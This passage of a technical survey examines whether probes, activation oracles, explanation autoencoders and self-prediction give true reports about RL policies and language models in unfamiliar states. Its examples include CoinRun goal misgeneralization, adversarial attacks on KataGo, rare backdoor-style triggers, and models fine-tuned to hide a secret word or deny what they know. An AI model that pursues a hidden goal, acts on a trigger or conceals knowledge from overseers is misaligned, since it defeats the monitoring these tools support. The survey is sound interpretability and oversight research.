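$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected return. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret wherever the cheese is in an unusual place, so those levels come up more often. The most advanced version, which computed the best possible return exactly, avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. In practice one usually has to estimate the best return from past attempts. With such estimates, the same method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the agent rarely did well enough by chance to show what was possible. The approach also needs correct rewards in the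 unusual levels and some way of generating them.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity with almost no new reward information. Their method, ACE, compared unlabelled images from 50 altered CoinRun levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the end and getting the coin. When a person picked the right one, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals. The evidence is limited because a company was testing its own proprietary method on a single game. But the person saw example images from cases where the two goals differed, so their choice settled a question that the training data left open.

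The wrong goals are at least somewhat predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, some of them on one object and others on two in succession. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score, so that

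$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to compare during training.

These preferences depended on the whole training history. After the second stage, agents were often still attracted to what they had learned to seek in the first, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so a rule about which feature an agent prefers may not carry over between tasks. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts preferences from the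 training history, but so far both the model and the scores come from small mazes.

### A Go program that was sure it was winning

An opponent can also create unfamiliar states, as the experimenters did in CoinRun by moving the coin. Go programs such as KataGo learn by playing against themselves, so they visit the states that two copies of the program produce. A different opponent can use legal moves to reach positions that would almost never occur in those games.

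KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search uses both outputs to look ahead, and its size is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. The strongest opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games (give or take about 12 points, because the sample is small). The opponent was not good at Go in general and lost to human amateurs.

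KataGo lost these games when the opponent captured a large group of its stones that formed a ring. For most of a typical lost game, its estimated chance of winning was above 99%. Often the estimate collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error with a standard score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. An estimate of 99% in a lost game scores

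$$-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6,$$

while a constant estimate of 50% would score only 0.69. On average, the error in lost games stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The opponent's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

KataGo's error differs from the CoinRun critic's because KataGo's search uses the win estimate to choose moves, so the error causes the blunder as well as hiding it. Running KataGo with its search on one of these positions shows exactly which move it would play, but we have to continue the game to find out that the move loses. Playing it out against another copy of KataGo might not reveal the problem, since the copy could miss the same capture. More search made the estimates more accurate in decisive positions, but not accurate enough to prevent the losses.

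### Defences that held only against known opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. A network trained this way eventually won all 50 games against the original opponent while using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

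Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again on later networks, along with two others. One alternated nine times between training an opponent and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Newly trained opponents beat all of them:

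| Defence | Visits | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| The same network against a different opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| More training on known positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The opponents and amounts of search differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. The 91% came from a new weakness unrelated to rings, while all the other losses involved rings again. The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One opponent's win rate against the network from the nine rounds was 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

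Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. It lowered what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. However, the opponent in these games was trained against KataGo, so the result doesn't show how the new network would fare against an opponent trained to beat it. The first defence also did well against a fixed opponent but failed against one that had adapted to it.

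Good results on known bad positions are therefore not enough to justify relying on a win estimate. The estimate could be accurate on every tested position and still be above 99% in the next game the policy loses.

### When a new state gets a familiar state's answer

A network can also treat an unfamiliar state as if it were a familiar one. Let $\phi(s)$ be the hidden activations that a report reads in state $s$. If an unfamiliar state $s'$ produces the same activations as a familiar state $s$, then for any function $g$ that the report computes from them,

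$$\phi(s') = \phi(s) \quad \Rightarrow \quad g(\phi(s')) = g(\phi(s)).$$

The report gives the familiar state's answer, with the same confidence, and no further training of $g$ alone can change this.

An unfamiliar state can produce the same activations as a familiar one. If the policy chooses its actions from those activations alone, it acts as it would in the familiar state. A report of its next action can then be correct, while a report of what will happen is wrong. If the report uses a separate network and only that network fails to distinguish the two states, the policy may act differently, and even the report of its next action can be wrong.

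In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the end of a level without a coin, which never occurred in training, about the same value as the familiar end with a coin. That value was roughly right for the familiar state and wrong for the new one. The hidden activations may still have differed. The researchers also looked at which pixels influenced the critic's output, and the coin sometimes stood out, though no more than the end wall did. The network may have registered the coin but made little use of it.

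The evidence from inside KataGo is mixed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that current Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. KataGo's developer has suggested that its convolutional network learned a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails for large groups. The network would then mistake a vulnerable ring for a safe group and answer accordingly. But the transformer had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

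Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of units in layer 26 responded very differently. KataGo's network therefore distinguished the two positions internally, even though it misjudged the ring. Training on ring positions changed the same units in much the same way as opening the ring did, which suggests that they are involved in the error. These results don't show whether the network was treating the ring as a familiar position, or which one.

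In the worst of Moalla and colleagues' collapsed policies, states were almost indistinguishable in the actor's last hidden layer, so a report based on that layer would also have failed to distinguish them.

### Behaviour tied to a rare trigger

A policy might behave normally except when its input contains a particular feature, or *trigger*. Someone may have deliberately trained the policy to do this, or the behaviour may have arisen by accident. In the small network, the second hidden unit worked like an accidental trigger, reversing the action beyond $x = 2.75$.

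If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of the states from which we draw our queries, the chance that $n$ independent queries all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a trigger occurs in one in a million states, a million random queries still have a 37% chance of missing it. A trigger that needs 40 independent yes/no features to have particular values occurs in about one random input in a trillion, so a computer running a million forward passes per second would take almost 13 days on average to find it once. If the trigger can't occur under the distribution we sample from, no number of queries will find it.

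Each of these forward passes gives a true answer, but together they don't show that the policy behaves normally everywhere. A solver can do better because an Unsat result covers every state in the region it searched, including any that contain the trigger. This only helps if the network is small enough for the solver to handle and we can describe a region that includes the trigger without knowing what the trigger is.

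A learned report can also fail because its training data contained too few triggered states. If there were none, training would not have taught it to predict the unusual behaviour. If there were a few, ignoring them would barely raise its average error, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents lost little by ignoring rare levels. A report trained on many triggered states could learn about the behaviour, but building that dataset requires knowing the trigger. A language model might be able to describe its own trigger when asked.

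### How each failure affects an answer

| Failure | Exact query | Learned report | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Gives the action correctly, but not whether it is any use | May go on predicting normal reward | Running the policy from that state in a simulator |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shows the wrong goal only in states where the two goals call for different actions | Fits both goals in training, and may follow neither the intended goal nor the policy's | Separating features that always occurred together in training |
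| Confident error against an opponent | Gives the next move correctly, but not that it loses | Can show near-certain victory until just before the loss | Games against an opponent trained to beat the current version |
| Mistaken identity | Gives the action in the new state correctly | Gives the answer for the familiar state | Changing only the feature that differs, then comparing the report with what happens |
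| Rare trigger | Shows normal behaviour unless the query includes the trigger | Predicts normal behaviour unless its training covered the trigger | A solver search over a region that includes the trigger, or a search aimed at unusual behaviour |

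## Do readings of hidden activations hold in unfamiliar states?

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's hidden activations differed between a closed ring and an open one, even though its win estimate was wrong about the danger. Hidden activations can therefore contain information that a policy's outputs don't show, which is the main reason to read them. A forward pass gives the exact activations in any state, but these are only numbers. Turning them into a statement such as "there is a coin ahead" usually takes a second trained function, so the statement is a report that depends on that function.

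### What a linear probe measures

The simplest such function is a *linear probe*. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the hidden activations $g$ for each one, and labels each with the correct answer to some question. Training then finds a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, so that the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

is highest for the correct answer. The network under study doesn't change.

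Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent had learned to plan without being given a model of its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. Planning ahead helps because one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers used probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. To get the labels, they let the agent finish the level and recorded what it did. Each probe has only 160 weights, because each square has 32 activations in a given layer and there are five possible answers (four directions and "never").

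Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because most squares involve no push and are labelled "never". If 80% of the labels were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be right 80% of the time. Bush and colleagues instead used the macro F1 score. For each possible answer, this combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds, then averages the results over all the answers. The probe that always answered "never" would score about 0.18 out of 1.

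A good score could also mean that the probe computed the answer itself. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. The agent's activations therefore contain a prediction of its own later pushes, in a form that a very simple function can extract. The decoded arrows usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow was sometimes missing. The picture alone doesn't show whether a missing arrow is a gap in the agent's plan or an error by the probe.

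The probes were tested on new levels, but these came from the validation split of the same collection as the training levels. The scores therefore show that the readings hold on new puzzles similar to the training levels.

### What a probe's label can hide

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the policy uses what the probe reads. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, using a simulated robot arm that learns to pick up objects. They first trained a separate network to compress camera images into short codes, then fed these codes to the policy network. After training, states with similar rewards lay close together in the policy's hidden activations. But a policy network with random weights showed a similar arrangement when it received the same codes, so the arrangement must have come from the codes. An untrained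 network that received the raw images showed no such arrangement.

The probe's own training data can also leave its meaning open, much as CoinRun's levels left the agent's goal open. Suppose one hidden number $c$ is 1 when the network registers the coin and 0 otherwise, and another, $w$, is 2 when it registers the end wall and 0 otherwise. In ordinary levels the two appear together. If we train a probe on those levels to detect the coin, logistic regression (the usual method) gradually approaches a multiple of

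$$0.4c + 0.8w - 1,$$

where a positive score means "coin". The score is 1 when both are present and −1 when neither is, so the probe is right in every ordinary level. For a wall without a coin the score is 0.6, and for a coin without a wall it is −0.6. The probe is wrong in both cases because the wall happens to produce the stronger signal. Its label still reads "coin", and no test on ordinary levels would contradict it.

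### Editing the network and watching the action

To find out whether a policy uses a property, researchers change the property inside the network and see what happens. If $d$ is the direction in the activations that seems to represent it, they replace $g$ with

$$g' = g + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and let the remaining layers compute the action as usual. If the action changes in the expected way, the later layers respond to that direction. Bush and colleagues did this with the Sokoban agent and could steer it into forming and carrying out plans that they had chosen. This is much better evidence of planning than the probe scores alone.

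*Understanding RL Vision* reports a related test on CoinRun. The researchers trained a network with PPO and looked for groups of units that responded to particular objects. They then edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to one kind of object. Buzzsaws caused the original network to fail in 0.37% of 10,000 levels. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws raised this to 12.76% but hardly changed failures caused by enemies, so the feature labelled "buzzsaw" did affect how the agent handled buzzsaws.

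However, when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent did much better, so it must still have had other ways to detect them. Further edits couldn't remove more than about half of this ability without harming the agent's other skills. A reading of this one feature could therefore show "no buzzsaw" in a state where the policy reacts to one.

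*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) tested a cheese-seeking network outside its training conditions. Some of the network's channels (sets of units that apply the same filter across the image) tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. When the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the policy usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been during training. Most predictions of the policy's destination based on the bottom-right location in those channels would therefore have been wrong. The channels influenced the policy, but so did a tendency from training that didn't show up in them.

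Edits also have a generalization problem. The vector $g'$ may be a combination that no state would produce, in which case the later layers process an input unlike anything in training. A large $\alpha$ could then change the action in a way that reveals little about how the policy normally works. Replacing activations with ones from a real state reduces this risk, but the other activations still come from a different state, so the mixture may be new.

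### Does diverse training make a network easier to read?

*Understanding RL Vision* found interpretable features only when networks were trained on many different levels. It proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which applies separately to low-level patterns, objects and overall strategy. For each of these, a network usually develops features that people can interpret if its training data varied enough in that respect, and usually doesn't otherwise. The proposed explanation is that a network trained on few levels can memorise them, while one trained on many needs features that work in new levels, and those features are more likely to match things people have words for.

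To test this, they trained two networks for each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged whether the features they found made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance did not indicate how interpretable a network was. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly along each level, apparently because the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features also picked out irrelevant background objects.

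The judgements were subjective, and the two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. They could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. *Understanding RL Vision* itself calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

If the hypothesis is right, features would be interpretable only along the dimensions that training varied, which would make policies harder to interpret in unfamiliar states. CoinRun randomises the layout of its levels, and the clearest features represented objects in the layout. But the coin was always at the end, so training did not push the network to represent it separately from its surroundings. In one case the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown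 shape next to a wall for a coin.

The game also has only a handful of visual patterns. When the researchers optimised images to strongly activate particular units, they mostly got featureless clouds of colour. They think this happened because the network relies on small configurations of pixels that work within the game but behave unpredictably across the full space of images. They got meaningful labels by looking at which game scenes activated each feature most. Those labels describe what a feature responds to in the game, but judging by the clouds, it may respond to very different things elsewhere.

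### Simplified copies that diverge

Many interpretation methods first simplify the activations. *Dimensionality reduction* keeps the few directions in which the activations vary most, and *clustering* replaces similar activations with one representative. To check that nothing important is lost, researchers run the network with the simplified activations and compare the results with the original outputs.

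In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show that this check can mislead. They trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, simplified the trained networks, and tested them on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar inputs and consistently less well on unfamiliar ones. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs correctly while the simplified version failed. In other cases the simplified version did better, which is more worrying for someone assessing a policy because they would be examining something that behaves better than the policy itself.

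The small network from earlier, whose visited states run from 0 to 1, shows how the match can break. Its hidden units are $\text{relu}(x)$ and $\text{relu}(x-2)$, and the second is 0 in every visited state. Dimensionality reduction therefore drops it, and this changes none of the outputs in those states. What remains is

$$\text{relu}(x) - 0.5,$$

which is exactly the report that gives the wrong action beyond $x = 2.75$. Nobody needed to train a separate report to get this error, since simplifying the policy's own activations was enough.

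A *sparse autoencoder* also simplifies activations. It approximates each one as a sum of learned directions $d_i$,

$$g \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and most of the strengths $f_i$ are 0 for any given input. The hope is that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, called a *feature*. But the autoencoder learns its directions from a particular set of activations. For the small network, activations from visited states would give it no reason to learn a direction for the second unit. At $x = 3$ that unit outputs 1 and the autoencoder would reconstruct it as 0, so the listed features would omit the very thing that reverses the action. The error in the reconstruction would at least be measurable, unlike the error in a probe's answer, which can't be checked without knowing the right one.

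### Probes on a language model with a secret

Researchers who read language models' activations often test their methods on models with a secret the researchers already know. For the *Taboo* game, they fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the conversation, so a method that finds it must have got it from the model's activations.

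Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each of the secret words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They trained linear probes to identify the secret word from the activations. The probes were almost always right, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the word, which might suggest that they work well in any situation.

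Bersia and Gaintseva caution against this conclusion. Examples from the same 20 copies appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising a copy from any trace left by fine-tuning. They also tried a method that needs no training, in which they subtracted the original model's average activations from those of the fine-tuned copies and used the model's own output layer to convert the difference into a ranking of words. The secret word ranked high when a cooperative copy was giving hints. When the copy was refusing to answer or discussing something unrelated, the word's rank was in some settings close to what shuffled labels would give.

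The near-perfect score is therefore evidence that each copy is identifiable, but weaker evidence that a probe could find the word in a copy outside its training data. Testing that would require holding out whole copies during training. Similarly, a probe trained and tested on states from the same few runs of a policy may have learned to recognise the runs.

### How an activation oracle answers questions

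A probe answers one fixed question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call *activation oracles*, to answer any natural-language question about another model's activations. Serrano and Warren's introspection oracle has to satisfy a condition on the acting policy, but nothing guarantees that an activation oracle's answers are true.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model that it will read, called the *target model*, and gets a small set of additional weights from training. To ask it a question, one first runs the target model on some text and stores its activations from one layer. The question to the oracle then begins with the layer's number and a row of placeholder tokens, one per stored activation, followed by ordinary text such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". Early in the oracle's own forward pass, the software changes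 its activation $h_i$ at each placeholder to

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the stored activation and the double bars denote length. The rest of the forward pass continues as normal, and the oracle writes its answer.

The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ and rescales it to the length of $h_i$, so activations from different layers have a similar scale. As a result, $v_i$ and $5v_i$ have the same effect. If the target model encoded something only in the length of an activation, the oracle couldn't recover it.

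Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about those instructions. The second kind were yes/no questions from seven classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the stored activations. This task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples. All the training activations came from the target model before any fine-tuning.

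### Results outside the oracle's training

Much of the testing used activations from fine-tuned models, which the oracles had never encountered. In the Taboo game, the oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, where the model followed a hidden instruction it had received in encoded form, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. In a third test, the oracle had to identify the user's gender, which models had learned in fine-tuning and would deny knowing. It beat methods using sparse autoencoders, which had been the best earlier way of reading the gender from the internals.

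The oracles also answered questions from seven classification datasets that weren't in their training data, on which untrained copies did only about as well as chance. They did less well at recovering facts about fictional people that the target models had learned through fine-tuning. Given only a person's name, the oracles for open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. How much of this shortfall comes from the oracles is unclear, because the target models' activations may not have contained the facts in any robust form. The target models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

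More varied training helped. The oracle trained on all three kinds of data did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Adding the prediction task also improved most results when Karvonen and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so the gain wasn't only due to having more data. This is encouraging because training on many kinds of question seems to improve an oracle's performance on new kinds. But each case in these tests had only one planted secret or behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once, and that their oracles often give wrong answers without indicating any uncertainty.

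### Confidence that carries no information

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether an oracle's uncertainty could be measured, using the Taboo game with 20 secret words. Each method was run for 6,000 trials on each of four oracles. One method asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another, called *forced choice*, computed the probability the oracle assigned to each of the 20 words and took the most probable one as its answer, instead of letting it write freely.

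The table shows how often the answers were right and how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The separation score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | Separation, stated confidence | Separation, forced choice |
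|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence didn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers. Forced choice shows that the oracles had far more information than their free answers revealed. Most wrong free answers didn't name any of the 20 words but gave something generic, such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real word.

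Forced choice requires a list that contains the answer, which someone looking for an unknown goal or trigger doesn't have. Torrielli and colleagues instead ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and measure confidence by how often the most common answer appears. In one example, the stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while this method gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. It separated right from wrong answers reasonably well on all four oracles, with scores between 0.72 and 0.89 at the default setting. Adjusting the method on five secret words with known answers made its percentages roughly match the success rate on the other words, but that adjustment may not carry over to, say, hidden goals.

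### Concepts the oracle doesn't report

Bersia and Gaintseva tried to improve oracles by training them on the model they would have to read, but this made them less accurate. On copies that gave helpful hints and were fine-tuned only on Taboo data, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 94% of cases. The figure fell to 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and to 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret.

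(The 94% is far above Torrielli and colleagues' 41% for the same base model. One difference is that Bersia and Gaintseva mostly read the activations over the target model's reply, while Torrielli and colleagues read the last ten tokens of the prompt. How often an oracle is right depends heavily on such choices.)

The blind spot was specific to the word. On a model with both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. A linear probe on the oracle's hidden activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, even though the oracle didn't write it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's additional weights from a group of middle layers, the probability of the word rose again.

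A plausible explanation is that all the oracles trained on the same questions and answers, none of which involved the secret. If every activation carries a trace of "leaf" and no correct answer mentions it, training favours an oracle that ignores the trace. A real hidden goal might leave a similarly constant trace in a model's activations. The evidence comes from one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller for copies that refused to give hints. It still shows that an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent, even if the oracle trained on exactly the right activations.

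### Explanations that invent details

Another approach removes the need for questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One, the *verbalizer*, describes an activation in words. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is to the original $h$, the higher the verbalizer's reward:

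$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

Training descriptions to contain enough information to rebuild the activation does not ensure that their claims are true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four released natural language autoencoders in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A separate language model that read only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But between 76% and 93% of the individual claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a sentence that gave the real name behind a stage name, one description offered several names, all invented.

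Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders and found that invented claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. This can happen because the reward doesn't penalise false claims. A false name may still help the reconstructor if it resembles the real one or tends to accompany similar activations, even though a person reading the description takes it literally.

The reward can also miss useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, always with length 1. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the average of left and right is zero, and the smallest expected error depends only on that average $\mu$:

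$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert = 2.$$

This is the same error as with no description, so the verbalizer gains nothing by outputting "horizontal". Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help a network remove the noise. If the noisy activation lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps because it excludes up. Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for one model, from 78% to 61% for another and from 81% to 73% for the third, so most claims were still unsupported.

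These percentages leave the true error rate uncertain, because another language model judged the claims against the text rather than against what the target model was computing. If the target model had inferred something that the text doesn't state, a correct description of that inference would count as unsupported. But that can't explain three wrong names for one person.

### Two generalization problems at once

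An oracle, a verbalizer or a probe is trained on a limited set of activations, just as a policy is trained on the states it visits. Apart from lucky guesses, its reading of a property in an unfamiliar state is right only if the policy network represents the property there and the tool reads that representation correctly. If the first condition held in 80% of unfamiliar states and the second in 80% of those, the reading would be right in only 64%. Predicting the action also requires the policy to use the property as it did in training, and the maze network often did not.

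Researchers can avoid some of this by training a probe on states that the policy never visited, since a forward pass gives activations for any input. For CoinRun, they could build levels with the coin and the wall in different places, and they would know the right labels because they placed the objects. Training on these levels would correct the probe that confuses the two, unless the policy network doesn't represent the coin separately from the wall, in which case no probe could distinguish them. Researchers also need to know which features to separate. Bersia and Gaintseva's results show that more training on the right activations can make a reader worse if the answers it trains on leave out what matters.

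## Can a language model say what it would do in unfamiliar situations?

A language model can answer questions about itself without a probe or an oracle. For example, someone can ask it whether it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The same weights produce the reply and the behaviour, but the reply is still a report. Its reliability in an untested situation therefore depends on how much computation the reply and the behaviour share.

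### Predicting a property of the next answer

Much of the later work builds on or disputes an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues in *Looking Inward* (2024). They tested *self-prediction* by asking a model how it would respond to a prompt, such as whether its answer would be even or odd if it had to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. They then gave the model the prompt itself in a separate conversation to see what it did. They asked about a property of the answer because a model could give the answer itself by ignoring the hypothetical wording and responding to the prompt. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

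Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer for that type of question would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets not used in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This doesn't yet show that the model has any special source of information, since 30,000 examples describe its habits quite well. To check, they fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first, a method called *cross-prediction*.

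| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of data can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

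Another result suggests that the models weren't just repeating information from their training examples. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut Llama 70B's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer each time, so they gave no direct information about these probabilities.

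For the second, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The fine-tuning changed its behaviour but included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new. But almost two thirds of its actual predictions did not match the new behaviour.

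### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model might predict its own behaviour by *self-simulation*. Suppose it is asked what the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. Some layers would compute the continuation, perhaps "Fuji", and later layers would pick out the "u". Binder and colleagues present this as speculation and didn't look for these steps inside the networks.

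If it is right, the model's prediction uses the same computation that produces the behaviour, like a report on the small network that uses the network's own computation of $b(x)$. An odd response to an unfamiliar prompt would then appear in the prediction too, provided that the words around the prompt don't disturb the computation.

A language model produces only one token per forward pass, so writing a 200-word film review takes at least 200 passes, each of which reads the output of the previous ones. A model that has to say immediately what it would write can't do all of this in the single pass before its first word. It could write the review first, but that amounts to running the model instead of asking it what it would do.

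The failures fit this account. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. GPT-4o also did no better than this when predicting the third word of its output, which suggests that the limit can come very early in a response.

In another test, models predicted whether Llama 70B would switch its answer when someone asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, and GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Since another model did at least as well, Llama's score does not show self-knowledge. Self-prediction training also did not consistently improve results on tests less like the training task, such as questions about the model's own circumstances or coordination with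 copies of itself.

### Tendencies that fine-tuning created

Self-simulation requires the exact prompt, but people often want to ask about something broader, such as whether the model tends to take risks. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to have particular tendencies, such as making risk-seeking choices, and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked. Some models had a tendency that appeared only when the input contained a trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had such a trigger, even when the question didn't contain it, but by default they couldn't say what it was. Such a report could alert a developer to a problem but wouldn't identify the states in which it occurs.

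Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used tendencies that no general knowledge could reveal. They trained models to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. For a character with preference weights $p_1$ to $p_5$, the value of a product $x$ is

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}},$$

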